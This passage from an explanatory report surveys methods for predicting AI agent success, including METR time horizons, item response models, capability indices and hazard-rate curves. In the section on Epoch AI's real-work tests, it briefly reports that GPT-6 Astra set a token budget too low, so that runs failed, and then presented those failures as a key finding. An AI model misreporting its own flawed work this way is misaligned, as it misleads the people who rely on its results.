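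Each predictor's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On familiar tasks, the ratings averaged 0.84, about the same as the trained Llama model. On tasks left out of training, they scored 0.81, against 0.79 for Llama and 0.74 for the word summary. On entirely new benchmarks, the ratings fell to 0.75, and the two text-based predictors fell much further.

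Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success on new tasks. That figure matches the paper's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks for GPT-4o, the most predictable of the 15 models. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

The predictor that uses ratings had only a two-point lead over the Llama predictor on new tasks, but it took about four seconds per model to train and test on an ordinary processor, while the Llama predictor took around 300 hours on a graphics chip. The ratings predictor's probabilities were also reliable, differing from actual success rates by about one percentage point on average for familiar tasks and four points for new benchmarks.

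The evidence for ADeLe doesn't yet cover agents. The newest language models in the study date from around the start of 2025, and all answered questions without tools. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones to make grading reliable, but much of what agents do involves such tasks. Each random forest also learns from one model's results on thousands of questions, so it can't predict how an untested model will perform. The best models answered some level 5 questions correctly, so measuring current models well would probably require harder questions.

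The rating for the amount of material points to another difficulty with long tasks. Ten additions in one question require no more reasoning than one addition, but they give ten chances to make a mistake. An agent that works for hours has far more chances, but it can also notice and fix some of its mistakes.

### Predicting success for coding agents

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted item response theory to agents that write code. (This is a different group from the one that fitted S-curves to METR's horizons.) They split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and another for the scaffold:

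P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

Switching to a scaffold whose ability score is one unit higher multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the model or task. Scoring models and scaffolds separately also makes it possible to combine results from different leaderboards, which rarely list the same pairing of model and scaffold but often share one or the other.

Ge and colleagues estimated the difficulty of new tasks from the task materials, which included the problem statement, the existing code, the tests that a solution must pass and a correct solution. They first fitted a Rasch model to past results to estimate how difficult those tasks were. They then trained a linear formula to predict those difficulties from a numerical summary of each task's text and a language model's ratings of features such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs.

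The table shows some of the AUROC results. The simple guess uses only an average success rate: the agent's for new tasks, the task's for new pairings and the language model's for new benchmarks. The upper limit comes from a model fitted to all the results, including those it had to predict.

| What is new | Benchmark | Simple guess | Prediction | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
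| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Pairing of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Pairing of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

(The whole-benchmark predictions use the language model's ratings alone, which did better there than the text summary or the two combined.)

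For new pairings, the predictions close at least 80% of the gap between the simple guess and the upper limit. This is the easiest case, because the training data include both the language model and the scaffold. For new benchmarks, the predictions close less than 40% of the gap. The method can't predict results for a new language model or scaffold, so it can't forecast future agents that use one.

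On SWE-bench Verified, ratings of the problem statement alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, and including the supporting materials raised it to 0.85. Those materials include the tests and a correct solution, so the improvement is useful to someone designing a benchmark, but not to a company that wants to know whether an agent can fix an unsolved bug.

Running a few tasks can also make the prediction unnecessary. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues predicted a new pairing's ability, before running it, about as accurately as a tester could estimate it from ten random tasks. By about 40 tasks, starting from the prediction no longer helped.

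The good results for new pairings of model and scaffold support adding their abilities together, at least for the agents in the data. A single scaffold score would predict badly if a scaffold helped some models far more than others. Ge and colleagues warn that this could change as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

### What human time leaves out

METR's curve estimates difficulty from human time alone, and assumes that multiplying the time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their analysis of METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their first model replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f:

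log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the system's ability and t is the human time. The steepness β and the curve f are the same for every system. The curve can bend, but a longer task can never be easier than a shorter one.

Their second model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so one two-hour task can be much harder than another. A task's difficulty is the value of f for its human time, plus an adjustment for its family of related tasks and another for the task itself.

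The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, although some take people more than ten times as long as others. A rise in the time horizon from 4 to 15 minutes therefore reflects a much smaller gain in ability than METR's chart suggests.

To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both models beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. However, much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual systems the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The straight line and the flexible curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the new models improve descriptions of past systems more than forecasts of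 future ones.

They also give little guidance about tasks longer than METR's, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that f stays straight for those tasks. It could flatten again, so that a modest gain in ability would lengthen horizons sharply, or it could steepen, so that horizons would grow more slowly.

Agents also pass or fail the same task more consistently than human time alone would predict. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if an agent's chance of success depended only on human time and each attempt were independent.

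Because repeated runs on the same task usually agree, retrying helps less than the success curve alone would suggest. Suppose an agent solves half of all one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on each task, three attempts will produce at least one success on 88% of them. If it always solves half of them and never solves the other half, three attempts will still solve only 50%. Nguyen and Fithian's second model includes a number for the agreement between runs, so it can describe this pattern, but it doesn't identify in advance which one-hour tasks an agent will always fail.

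In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual calculation by estimating human time from AI results. They fitted the two-parameter formula to passes and failures on several benchmarks, including METR's earlier set of 170 tasks. When they compared the fitted difficulties with METR's human times, a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. Each unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. A line could fit this well over the full range of tasks even if the relationship were flat in the middle.

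With that line, Liu and colleagues could estimate human times on other benchmarks without timing anyone. On Cybench, the set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of their estimates were between half and twice the time the first human solvers took. Two leading language models did worse when they estimated times from the task descriptions, and so did a simpler method that used only success rates. But the test covered only challenges that at least one AI model had solved, because results can't show how hard a task is if every model fails it. BRIDGE is therefore least useful for tasks that no current agent can do, which are the ones that matter most to forecasters.

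Liu and colleagues also found that horizons double about every six months, close to METR's estimate. They used METR's timings to convert difficulty into hours and included METR's tasks in the fit, so their result is only partly independent, though they call it an independent reproduction. It does show that AI results from other benchmarks are compatible with METR's trend.

### Predicting agents from cheaper tests

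A newly released model has no record on agent tasks, but testers can quickly give it ordinary questions. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's scores on four agent benchmarks from its results on 100 such questions. They chose the questions from 19 cheaper benchmarks, picking those on which existing models' results best tracked their agent scores. They used 14 models, all running in the same scaffold, and predicted each model's agent scores using those of only the other 13.

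The predictions missed by 3.8 percentage points on average and correctly identified the better model in 84% of pairs. Asking the questions cost less than a hundredth as much as running the full agent tests. Accuracy varied between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 2.1 points, but the correlation between predicted and actual scores was a moderate 0.61. The error there was probably small partly because the 14 models had similar scores.

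Some of the chosen questions have no obvious connection to the agent tasks. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix bugs described in text, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen for it involved images. Song and colleagues suggest that these questions separate the leading models most sharply, while most of the models can already answer the coding questions. If so, skill with images predicts bug fixing because strong models tend to be good at both. A developer who trained a model on picture puzzles could then raise its predicted score without making it better at fixing bugs.

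The method also picked from nearly 60,000 candidate questions using the results of only 13 models at a time, so some candidates will match agent scores by chance. Predicting the score of a model left out of the selection partly guards against this, but all 14 models come from roughly the same period. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models with a substantially different design or training method, and recommend updating the set of models regularly.

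Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, looked more closely at how ordinary abilities carry over to agent work. They collected 1,451 runs in which 15 models from eight families handled requests from simulated bank customers. Each model had seven scores from ordinary benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning, using knowledge and recognising uncertainty. An AI pipeline also scored each full run on seven aspects of the agent's behaviour, including planning, choosing actions, recovering from errors and knowing when to stop.

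They then predicted each model family's results using only data from the other seven families, so that the predictions couldn't rely on closely related models. Predicting the average task score for every model gave an error of 8.5 points. Using the benchmark scores reduced the error to 6.9 points, using the behaviour scores reduced it to 4.8, and using both reduced it to 4.6.

The benchmark scores therefore contained some information about agent performance but missed a lot. They predicted that Gemini 3.1 Pro would have the highest overall behaviour score of the 15 models, at 68.5, but it scored 54.8, the second lowest. Claude Fable 5 scored 8 points above its prediction. When Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two groups, models that scored above or below their predictions in one group tended to do the same in the other, so the gaps were not just luck with particular tasks. The benchmark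 scores were least informative about recovering from errors and knowing when to stop, which ordinary question-and-answer tests rarely require.

Behaviour scores predict success better, but this is less useful than it looks because the scores come from the same runs as the task results. By the time testers can score an agent's behaviour, they already know whether it succeeded. The scores might still predict results on other tasks, but Guo and colleagues tested them only on banking.

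The researchers also tested whether correcting a particular mistake would make a failing run succeed. They restored agents to a point partway through a task, repaired a flawed step or damaged a sound one, and let the agents continue. In most groups of cases, the average task score didn't change. In one case, correcting the name of a tool led to success once, but not when they repeated the experiment. A low score for planning or choosing actions therefore helps describe an unsuccessful run, but it doesn't show that fixing that weakness would have changed the outcome.

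## Is there a single scale of capability to predict?

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both express an AI system's capability as a number. Forecasters then subtract these numbers, draw lines through them and ask whether progress is speeding up. These uses only make sense if the numbers are on the right kind of scale.

### What temperature scales allow

Someone who touches several objects can rank them from coldest to hottest. This ranking is an ordinal scale, which gives the order but not the size of the gaps. Celsius is an interval scale, where equal differences stand for equal amounts, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C. But its zero is the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, which makes it a ratio scale. In kelvin, 10°C is about 283 and 20°C is about 293, so 20°C is about 3.5%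 hotter.

A claim that one model is better than another needs only an ordinal scale. "Progress sped up in 2024" compares the sizes of steps, so it needs an interval scale, and "twice as capable" needs a ratio scale. If we know only the order of four successive models, we can score them equally well as 1, 2, 3 and 4, which shows steady progress, or as 2, 4, 8 and 16, which shows acceleration.

Gregory Lewis, a critic of time horizons whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that existing measures of AI capability are reliable only as rankings. Some are valid interval or ratio scales, but of something other than capability. Chess ratings, for example, measure the odds of winning. The best chess programs never lose to a human, so by that measure they are infinitely better, but few people would say they are infinitely better at chess. They win partly because they never blunder. Likewise,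 the number of correct answers on a maths test is a ratio scale, but someone who gets six right isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four.

### Where an index gets its intervals

Statisticians call the S-shaped curve in Epoch AI's formula, the logistic function, a link function. Lewis points out that the choice of curve determines how much capability a given rise in score represents. On the logistic curve, raising a score from 88% to 99% takes an increase in capability about 30% larger than raising it from 50% to 88%. On the cumulative normal curve, another standard S-shape, the two increases are almost equal. Both curves often fit benchmark data about equally well.

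Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad picture. Replacing each model's index score with its rank barely changes the chart, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. But rank is a bad measure of progress. If a company released one large upgrade as a hundred small ones, its newest model would climb a hundred places instead of one.

A more serious problem is that benchmark makers design tests to separate the current models. If newer tests are more sensitive to small differences in ability, a real slowdown could still look like steady progress. Epoch AI's method can correct for this because it also estimates how steep each benchmark's curve is, but it has to assume that all the curves have the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the data show only how the models rank.

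Lewis suspects that this affected the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024. Models trained to reason at length arrived that year, along with many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. In Epoch AI's fit, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's chart also bends upwards in 2024, around the point where models had mastered the suite's very short tasks and progress began to depend on longer ones. Small differences in reliability have a larger effect on tasks made of many short actions. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time completes 50 in a row about 61% of the time, while one at 98% does so about 36% of the time. If Lewis is right, both measures are distorted in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence of a real acceleration. He calls his evidence far from conclusive. Models did improve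 at reasoning in 2024, so a real acceleration would look much the same.

### One set of results, two shapes

Epoch AI's index has risen in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same trend on different vertical scales. METR's success curve is also logistic, and it measures ability as the logarithm of the time horizon. On METR's suite, each additional six percentage points in a model's overall success rate corresponds to roughly one doubling of its time horizon, so a rise from 30% to 60% means about five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

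Nguyen and Fithian found something similar with their item-response model. Its ability estimates, rescaled to match METR's chart, accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons, and fitted those horizons more closely than the model's own new horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may inadvertently be measuring general ability on the suite rather than a time horizon in the strict sense. They add that the close match would have failed if the relationship between human time and difficulty had been less linear.

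Lewis thinks the straight line is closer to what people mean by capability, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as it gets harder for them. His strongest example compares METR's later estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (719 minutes). If minutes were units of capability, the step from one to the other would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. This is a good reason not to measure capability in minutes, but it relies on intuition, and Lewis acknowledges that people's sense of ability might be logarithmic, like their sense of loudness.

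A researcher who helped build METR's suite has replied to this kind of argument. METR deliberately chose tasks with a wide range of lengths, and its main empirical finding was that success rates follow a logistic curve in the logarithm of the time humans take. This result wasn't guaranteed, since on some other benchmarks task length is only weakly related to difficulty for AI systems. The researcher also thinks it is natural for time to grow exponentially with complexity, because a complex task breaks down into several simpler ones, each of which breaks down further. Doubling an agent's time horizon needn't make it feel twice as good, because its user steps in half as often but has more code to understand each time. The researcher guessed that on very long tasks a doubled horizon might speed up work by only a factor of about 1.2.

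The reply is a good defence of the horizon as a prediction. An agent's chance of completing a four-hour task doesn't depend on which scale of capability is right. But the guess about speed also supports Lewis's view, since it implies that an agent's usefulness grows much more slowly than its horizon.

### Why one number still predicts a lot

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists find the same pattern in people, whose scores on very different mental tests all correlate, and they summarise it with a general factor called *g*. For AI models, a single number can capture much of the information in a long list of scores. That is why 100 questions that cost little to run could predict scores on agent benchmarks to within about four points, as the previous chapter described.

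The correlation doesn't establish that one underlying ability causes all the scores. Suppose models differ in 100 unrelated skills, and each benchmark draws on a random 50 of them. Any two benchmarks will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. An analyst would find a general factor in these scores, even though no single ability causes them.

Time could also produce the correlation. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies grow together because both increase with age. Newer AI models usually have more computing power, better data and more training in many skills at once, so their scores would rise together even if the skills were unrelated.

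The explanation matters when developers change how they train models. If one ability underlies all the scores, training that raises it should improve performance everywhere. If the scores reflect many separate skills, intensive training in maths could raise an index made up largely of maths benchmarks and improve little else.

Epoch AI's own data show some separation between skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. These gaps are small, and a model's score can shift by as much as the two-point overall gap. By late October, Fable 5.1's overall score was 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

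### Equal on the index, unequal at work

A larger difference appeared in November 2026, when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had just reported a record index score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it. If the index fully measured capability, the two should have done about equally well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand and that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Neither they nor four other models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

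The test continued a series that began in October with six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used a rubric listing what they would require from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model. A model that scored 65% still failed, because someone would have to correct its work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

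In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 65%. In November, Anthropic's newer model scored 17 points higher and OpenAI's scored the same, although both companies' index scores had risen. Comparing the two months is valid only if both rounds were equally hard.

Fable 5.2 did better on these tasks, but the 17-point gap can't show how much more capable it is. With only 11 tasks, a model could fall that far behind by doing very badly on two of them. The tasks also come from one research organisation, whose staff set the standard. As with any benchmark, the rubric's items differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues warn that a model at 65% isn't necessarily 65% of the way to automating the work, since it may have met the easier requirements first.

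Epoch AI also changed the test to suit current models, as Lewis says benchmark makers do. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt. Removing such tasks keeps the test focused on what AI still can't do, but models then get no credit for what they can already do.

A different set of work tasks reversed the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, so their average isn't neutral either. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite doing badly at software engineering. Its predecessor had also trailed in software engineering on Epoch AI's data, so separate scores for different kinds of work might have predicted this weakness when the overall index did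 not.

### Five questions about a measure

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for judging whether a scale such as the time horizon has construct validity, meaning that it captures what people take it to measure:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
2. Can one number for a task's difficulty and one for an AI system's ability describe the results well, or would more numbers do much better?
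3. Does the outside yardstick, such as human time, have the same objective meaning for every task? Does it capture something worth measuring, and have researchers measured it well?
4. Does the yardstick predict which tasks AI systems find hard?
5. Do equal differences on the scale mean the same thing all along it?

Their own analysis assumes that the answers to the first three questions are yes. The Epoch AI test gives some reason to doubt the first two assumptions, at least for an index of general capability. As for the third, METR found that on tasks from its own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the professionals it hired. Whether a task counts as a "two-hour task" therefore depends partly on whom METR timed.

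On the last two questions, METR's suite does worst between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat. Lewis's objection weakens this finding less than most, because another link function would stretch or compress the difficulty scale but keep tasks of equal difficulty equal. The nearly straight line outside that range is less certain, because its shape depends on the logistic curve Nguyen and Fithian assumed.

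### Should researchers give up on general capability?

One response is to ask about specific concerns instead of how capable AI is in general. Someone worried about cyberattacks, for example, can look at incidents, insurance premiums and performance on hacking tests. Lewis favours this approach for now, and considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's overall importance. But economic measures such as revenue and employment also depend on prices, regulation and how quickly companies adopt new tools.

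Giving up the idea of a single scale entirely seems to go too far. People can often compare the sizes of gaps without having a unit for them. Almost everyone would agree that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Some definitions are also plainly wrong, such as defining musicianship as how fast someone can play. If capability were merely whatever a chosen test measured, nobody could object to a bad test.

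The other response is to wait for a better theory, as happened with temperature. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol expand unevenly, and by different amounts. Scientists gradually improved their instruments and theories together, until thermodynamics gave them a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid. AI researchers attempting something similar have some advantages over psychologists, because they can rerun a model from the same starting point and remove parts of it to see what changes.

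The early study of temperature had a better starting point than the study of AI capability has. Different thermometers roughly agreed, and anyone could check them against the fixed points of freezing and boiling water. The main measures of AI progress differ even on whether it is linear or exponential, and the tests keep changing with the models. A common scale would be convincing if separately developed tests, including some not used to build it, showed gaps of the same size between models once their scores were converted to it.

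Many useful forecasts don't need such a scale. We can check a prediction that an agent will complete 70% of a defined set of tasks without settling what capability is. Claims that capability is accelerating do need a scale, because they depend on the size of the steps on it. Someone who expects AI to speed up research could instead predict how many days a particular kind of project will take next year.

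## Do agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer?

To forecast an agent's success on a four-hour task from its results on shorter ones, we need to know how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) used METR's data to propose that an agent has roughly the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. This is the simplest answer, and it gives the constant-risk curve from the first chapter.

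### One half-life per agent

The chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. If it is a constant λ per minute, the chance of getting through t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

This chance falls to one half at the time horizon h, so λ must equal ln 2 / h. Substituting that gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, every extra h of human time halves the chance of success, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, with h as the half-life. Like an atom that hasn't decayed, an agent that has worked for three hours without failing is as likely to get through the next hour as it was to get through the first.

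The horizon for any other success rate p is

t = h × log₂(1/p)

An agent with a one-hour horizon therefore has an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, a 90% horizon of 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten.

The constant-rate model treats a long task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right and the same chance on Tuesday, it gets both days right only 25% of the time, so an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. The steps can differ in length. In Ord's model, one 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks.

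The model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's original results doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. Halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate. Using a doubling time of seven months, Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

### How well the constant rate fits

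Ord drew exponential curves, which represent a constant failure rate, over METR's charts for six agents. The exponential curves fitted some agents better than METR's S-shaped curves and others worse. Overall they fitted about as well, with one adjustable constant instead of two. Ord didn't run a formal statistical comparison and called the results only suggestive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise.

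Human success rates did not fit a constant failure rate. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight 90-minute half-lives, so a constant failure rate predicts 0.4% success. (The paper gives about 6%, which understates the mismatch.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the human curve pools people of different abilities, and the more able ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the curve would flatten out even if each person failed at a constant rate.

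He also asked whether the pattern held on other tasks. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested this on 50 problems that combine mathematics with programming. They based each problem's length on its five fastest human solvers, sorted the problems into six groups by length, and fitted a constant failure rate to each AI system's average success in each group. The fit accounted for 92% of the variation between groups for the median system, 99% for GPT-5.4, and only 47% for GPT-5.1.

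These results are weaker evidence for a constant failure rate than they appear. Holmes and Schmitt had to drop any group in which a system solved nothing, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Those groups show most clearly how success falls on hard problems. They also point out that a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical insight, after which little work remains. If an exponential curve fits even these problems, a good fit can't be strong evidence that agents fail by getting one of many steps wrong.

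*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested whether ten models fail at a constant rate per step, using 23,392 runs, and found large departures from that pattern. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded on 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The average success rate across all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose to 52.1% on very long ones. A constant failure rate could not produce that rise if length were all that mattered.

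METR's choice of tasks also weakens the step-by-step rationale. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post by one of METR's time-horizon researchers, says that METR tries to avoid ten-hour tasks that split easily into ten one-hour tasks. Its longer tasks may instead require more judgement, more specialised knowledge or better time management, any of which could make an agent more likely to fail during an hour of a long task than during an hour of a short one. The post attributes some of the pattern to random failures, but cautions against assuming that the time a human needs for a task is proportional to the number of steps an agent takes.

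### Letting the rate change

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose risk of failure changes with age. It adds one constant, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The corresponding hazard rate is

λ(t) = ln 2 × (k/h) × (t/h)^(k−1)

When k is 1, the last factor disappears and the rate is constant. When k is above 1, the rate rises with time, as it does for a part that wears out. When k is below 1, the rate falls, as it does for a product whose defects mostly show up in the first few days. At k = 0.6, the rate drops by about 24% each time t doubles.

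Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for people. It was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. More capable models had much lower hazard rates overall, but their k was not clearly higher or lower. He suggested that progress so far had made agents less likely to fail without giving them the human pattern, in which someone who gets through the start of a task rarely fails later. He also warned that he was estimating two related constants from little data, especially for older models that failed almost every task.

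For an agent with a one-hour horizon, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 shortens the 80% horizon from 19 minutes to 9 and the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to 3, but raises success on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20%. A person with the same one-hour horizon and a k of 0.37 would complete 31% of four-hour tasks, but have an 80% horizon of less than three minutes.

Ord had already raised a problem with the comparison with people. Each model gets its own curve, while the human curve mixes many people, which alone would lower the human k. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even for a single model, a falling failure rate needn't mean that the risk falls within any one task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

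Errors in the human times also lower the fitted k. If METR records some two-hour tasks as one-hour tasks and vice versa, success will seem to depend less on length than it does. In a March note, METR (2026) tried to estimate the effect on several curves by adding more noise to the times, seeing how the fits changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the Weibull horizons before and after the correction imply that k rises from about 0.5 to about 0.66. The correction is very uncertain, but it suggests that part of the gap between the fitted k and 1 comes from measurement error.

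### Ord changes his mind

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded from Hamilton's results that his earlier hypothesis of a constant failure rate was probably wrong. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, because the constant-rate curve is a special case of the Weibull, which can therefore always fit at least as well. He took a k of about 0.6 as typical for agents.

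His revised view implies that agents do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones, than he previously thought. Someone who can check the results and try again would need about five attempts per success on a four-hour task instead of sixteen. Someone who needs the work right the first time would be worse off, because agents would fail more often on the short tasks where they are most reliable.

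Ord also reported a failed prediction of his own. Before METR's data on Claude Opus 4.5 were available, he had seen Hamilton's preliminary results and felt quite sure that this model would have a more human k. It had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which is what a lower k produces. But its estimated k was similar to other agents'. Ord was puzzled, and suggested that the data for any one model may be too noisy to reveal much about the shape of its curve.

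### The 99% horizon

METR's success curve is known as the log-logistic, and its formula can be rewritten as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In the first chapter's example, β was about 1.17. The table compares the curve from that example with the other two, all for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 4 hours | Success at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% | about one in a trillion |
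| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% | 0.2% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1.17 | 18 minutes | 71 seconds | 16% | 1.3% |

Existing data barely favour either of the two-constant curves, the Weibull and the log-logistic. Hamilton compared them on 14 language models, and each curve fitted seven of the models better. An analysis that combined the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. The two curves also performed about equally well in METR's test on held-out task families. But according to Ord, the log-logistic gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as the Weibull does, which is similar to the gap in the table. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing any data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

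The size of that gap depends on how analysts fit the curves. In the table, the Weibull and log-logistic horizons differ by a factor of two at 80%. Lowering β to 0.73 cuts the log-logistic's 80% horizon to 9 minutes, the same as the Weibull's, and its 99% horizon to 7 seconds, only about twice the Weibull's 3 seconds. METR's two fits for Opus 4.6 also nearly agree at 80%. Both put its 50% horizon at 11 to 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour, which implies 99% horizons of roughly 20 seconds for the log-logistic and 8 seconds for the Weibull.

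That result is hard to take literally. Both fits rely on a handful of failures on easy tasks, which flatten the whole curve, as the chapter on forecasts described. The causes of failure on ten-second questions and ten-hour projects may also be unrelated. Finally, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, whereas all three curves show success falling smoothly through that range.

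Agents may also have some chance of failing no matter how short the task is. METR tried a version of its curve that multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, after research suggested that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. This version did about as well as the original on held-out task families. In the one-hour example, the change cuts the log-logistic's 99% horizon from 71 seconds to 39. There is no longer a 99.9% horizon, because the predicted success rate never exceeds 99.5%.

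Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take a much larger and cleaner set of tasks. In January, a main contributor to METR's time-horizon paper estimated that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with broken instructions or faulty scoring in far fewer than 1% of them (METR, 2026). METR's entire current suite has 228 tasks. If 2% of tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. For failure rates around one in 10,000, Hamilton thought telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

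This uncertainty affects forecasts of when companies could leave agents unsupervised. Suppose agents now succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, their horizons double every 131 days, and the curve keeps its shape. They would reach 99% on one-hour tasks in about two years under the log-logistic curve in the table, but in more than three and a half years under the Weibull. Forecasters who agree on METR's trend could therefore disagree by a year and a half about when agents will be this reliable.

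### Adding up surprisals

Cozmin Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, took a more general approach that doesn't assume any particular failure rate. Ududec, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides a task into n steps, each necessary for success. Let π₁ be the chance that an agent does the first step well enough, π₂ the chance that it does the second well enough given that it did the first, and so on. The chance of completing the task is the product

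S = π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ

The surprisal of a step is −ln πᵢ. It is zero for a step that the agent always gets right and grows as success becomes less likely. Since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, the product becomes

S = e^(−(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ))

where sᵢ is the surprisal of step i. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right adds about 0.01 at every step. The total is about 1, so it completes the task about 37% of the time.

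So far this is only the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence of events, including one in which errors make later errors more likely. The predictions come from an assumption about how the total grows. If it grows in proportion to n, the result is a constant failure rate. Ududec assumed that it grows roughly as a power of n, with some noise, and fitted a formula of the form

log(total surprisal) = model effect + α log n + task effect + noise

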